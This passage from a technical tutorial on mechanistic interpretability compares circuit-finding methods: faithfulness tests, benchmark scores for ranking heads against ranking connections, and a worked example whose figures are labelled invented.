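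- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that does nothing.

For the last test, they needed examples of connections that do nothing. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's connections and recorded the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. They counted a connection in the circuit as unnecessary if the change from removing it was not clearly larger than most of the recorded changes.

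| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Python documentation | Indirect object | Year ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The minimality entry for the documentation circuit is doubtful, because the paper's appendix reports that fewer than half of that circuit's connections stood out from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about 50% in the year-range circuit, without much change in faithfulness.

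A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it performs almost as well as the model, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail. The indirect object circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, more than any other circuit from a trained model. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

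The indirect object circuit was also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its performance is not due to chance. But such large circuits are easier to beat than they may seem, because they can still miss connections the task needs. If a task needed 50 particular connections and a random circuit had a 90% chance of including each, it would include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

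### Heads or connections

The same benchmark provides the broadest comparison of methods that rank heads with methods that rank connections. Mueller and colleagues avoid judging a method by one circuit of one size. They use its ranking to build circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculate two scores from the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

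where $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the connections. CPR rewards finding whatever helps performance, so higher is better. CMD rewards matching the model, including the parts that hurt it, so lower is better. A negative name mover belongs in a circuit judged by CMD but not necessarily in one judged by CPR. The table gives CMD for indirect object identification.

| Ranking | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters |
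|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Nodes, by one gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Nodes, by integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Connections, by one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Connections, by integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Connections, by exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Connections, by a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

Ranking connections did far better than ranking nodes (components such as heads and MLPs). Part of the difference comes from how circuit size is measured. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of whole heads quickly reaches the size limit. This penalty is fair if the aim is a short description of a mechanism, but it doesn't mean that the node methods picked the wrong heads.

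Exact patching was the best method in GPT-2 small but much worse than its approximations in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. Exact patching also measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the same task, exact patching identified the right connections with an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, while the best gradient method reached 0.81.

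The benchmark tests circuits by inserting counterfactual values, which favours methods that search the same way. In GPT-2 small, the single-gradient method scored 0.03 (lower is better) when it searched with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants. These figures do not show that counterfactual values are better for other purposes.

CMD also depends very little on small circuits, since half of the range it integrates over consists of circuits with more than half of the connections. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the connections and everything from 2% onwards, its score would be about 0.015. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to understand.

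### What each method needs and misses

The table below compares the methods for a model with $H$ heads. The number of runs is for one prompt, or one matched pair.

| Method | Question it answers | Data | Runs | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | How much does the model need the head's output, or its variation between prompts? | Task prompts; for means, comparable positions | $H + 1$, plus runs to calculate the means | A head that every task needs | A head with backups |
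| Learned gates | Which heads can stay or go when all are adjusted together? | Prompts with the right text | Many training steps, in three fits and several repeats | A head that matters only after others are off | One of two interchangeable heads |
| Noising | Does the clean run need the head's clean value? | Matched prompts | $H + 2$ | A head that carries an unintended difference between the prompts | A name mover with backups |
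| Denoising | Is the head's clean value enough to restore the behaviour? | Matched prompts | $H + 2$ | A head the intact model can do without | A duplicate token head, whose signal needs the names as well |
| Path patching | Does this connection carry the effect? | Matched prompts and chosen receivers | 2, plus one per sender and one per connection | A "direct" connection that runs through an MLP | A head that acts through an untested receiver |
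| Gradient approximation | Which components are worth patching? | Matched prompts | 2 forward, 1 backward | A head whose effect soon levels off | A head that acts through saturated attention |

The errors in the last two columns are largely different, which is the main reason to combine methods.

### An unfamiliar head in a large model

Suppose a researcher notices that head 41.7 attends to "Mary" in the running sentence and wants to know what the head does. The model has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. The researcher has 200 matched pairs of prompts, has confirmed that changing the prompt has a large total effect, and has set other pairs aside for later. All the results below are invented.

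The researcher starts with noising and denoising because, for a single head, they take only four runs per pair, or 800 in all. If noising lowers the logit difference by 0.2 and denoising raises it by 1.5, the head can promote the right name, but the model hardly depends on it to do so. Had the researcher started with ablation, they might have seen a loss of about 0.2 and stopped before finding that the head can promote the name.

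A gradient approximation then gives a shortlist of other heads that might work with this one. Patching every head exactly would take about a million runs for each direction, while the approximation takes 600 passes. The researcher should use a version that corrects for saturated attention, then patch the top heads exactly to remove false positives. Heads that act only as backups may not appear on the shortlist, so conditional co-ablation is a useful addition.

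**Path patching** shows which connections carry a head's effect. Head 41.7 has 2,432 heads after it, and so 7,296 possible connections to their queries, keys and values. With 20 later heads on the shortlist, the researcher needs to test only 60 of these, plus the connection to the logits. If changing only the connection to the logits lowers the logit difference by 1.4, the head writes the answer itself, and the small noising effect must come from later components that respond to its loss. If noising had instead had an effect of 1.5 and denoising almost none, the connections to later heads would have been more promising to test.

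Mean ablation can now test whether two later heads from the shortlist can replace head 41.7. Removing 41.7 alone reduces performance by 0.2, removing the two later heads reduces it by 0.3, and removing all three reduces it by 2.2. The effect of removing 41.7 therefore rises from 0.2 to 1.9 when the later heads are also removed, as expected if they can replace it. Repeating the ablations on an unrelated task, and on random heads from the same layers, would show whether the effect is specific to this task and these heads. Zero ablation is worth adding only if someone intends to delete the head.

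The last step is to assemble the heads and connections into a circuit and ablate everything outside it, using the pairs set aside at the start. The test should ablate connections because the claim is about them. The researcher should report how the result varies between prompts, repeat the test with both means and resampled values, and check the circuit for completeness by removing the suspected backup heads from both the circuit and the full model.

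If nobody can write matched prompts for the task, learned gates are a better starting point. Any later step that needs a counterfactual prompt has to wait until the researcher narrows the task.
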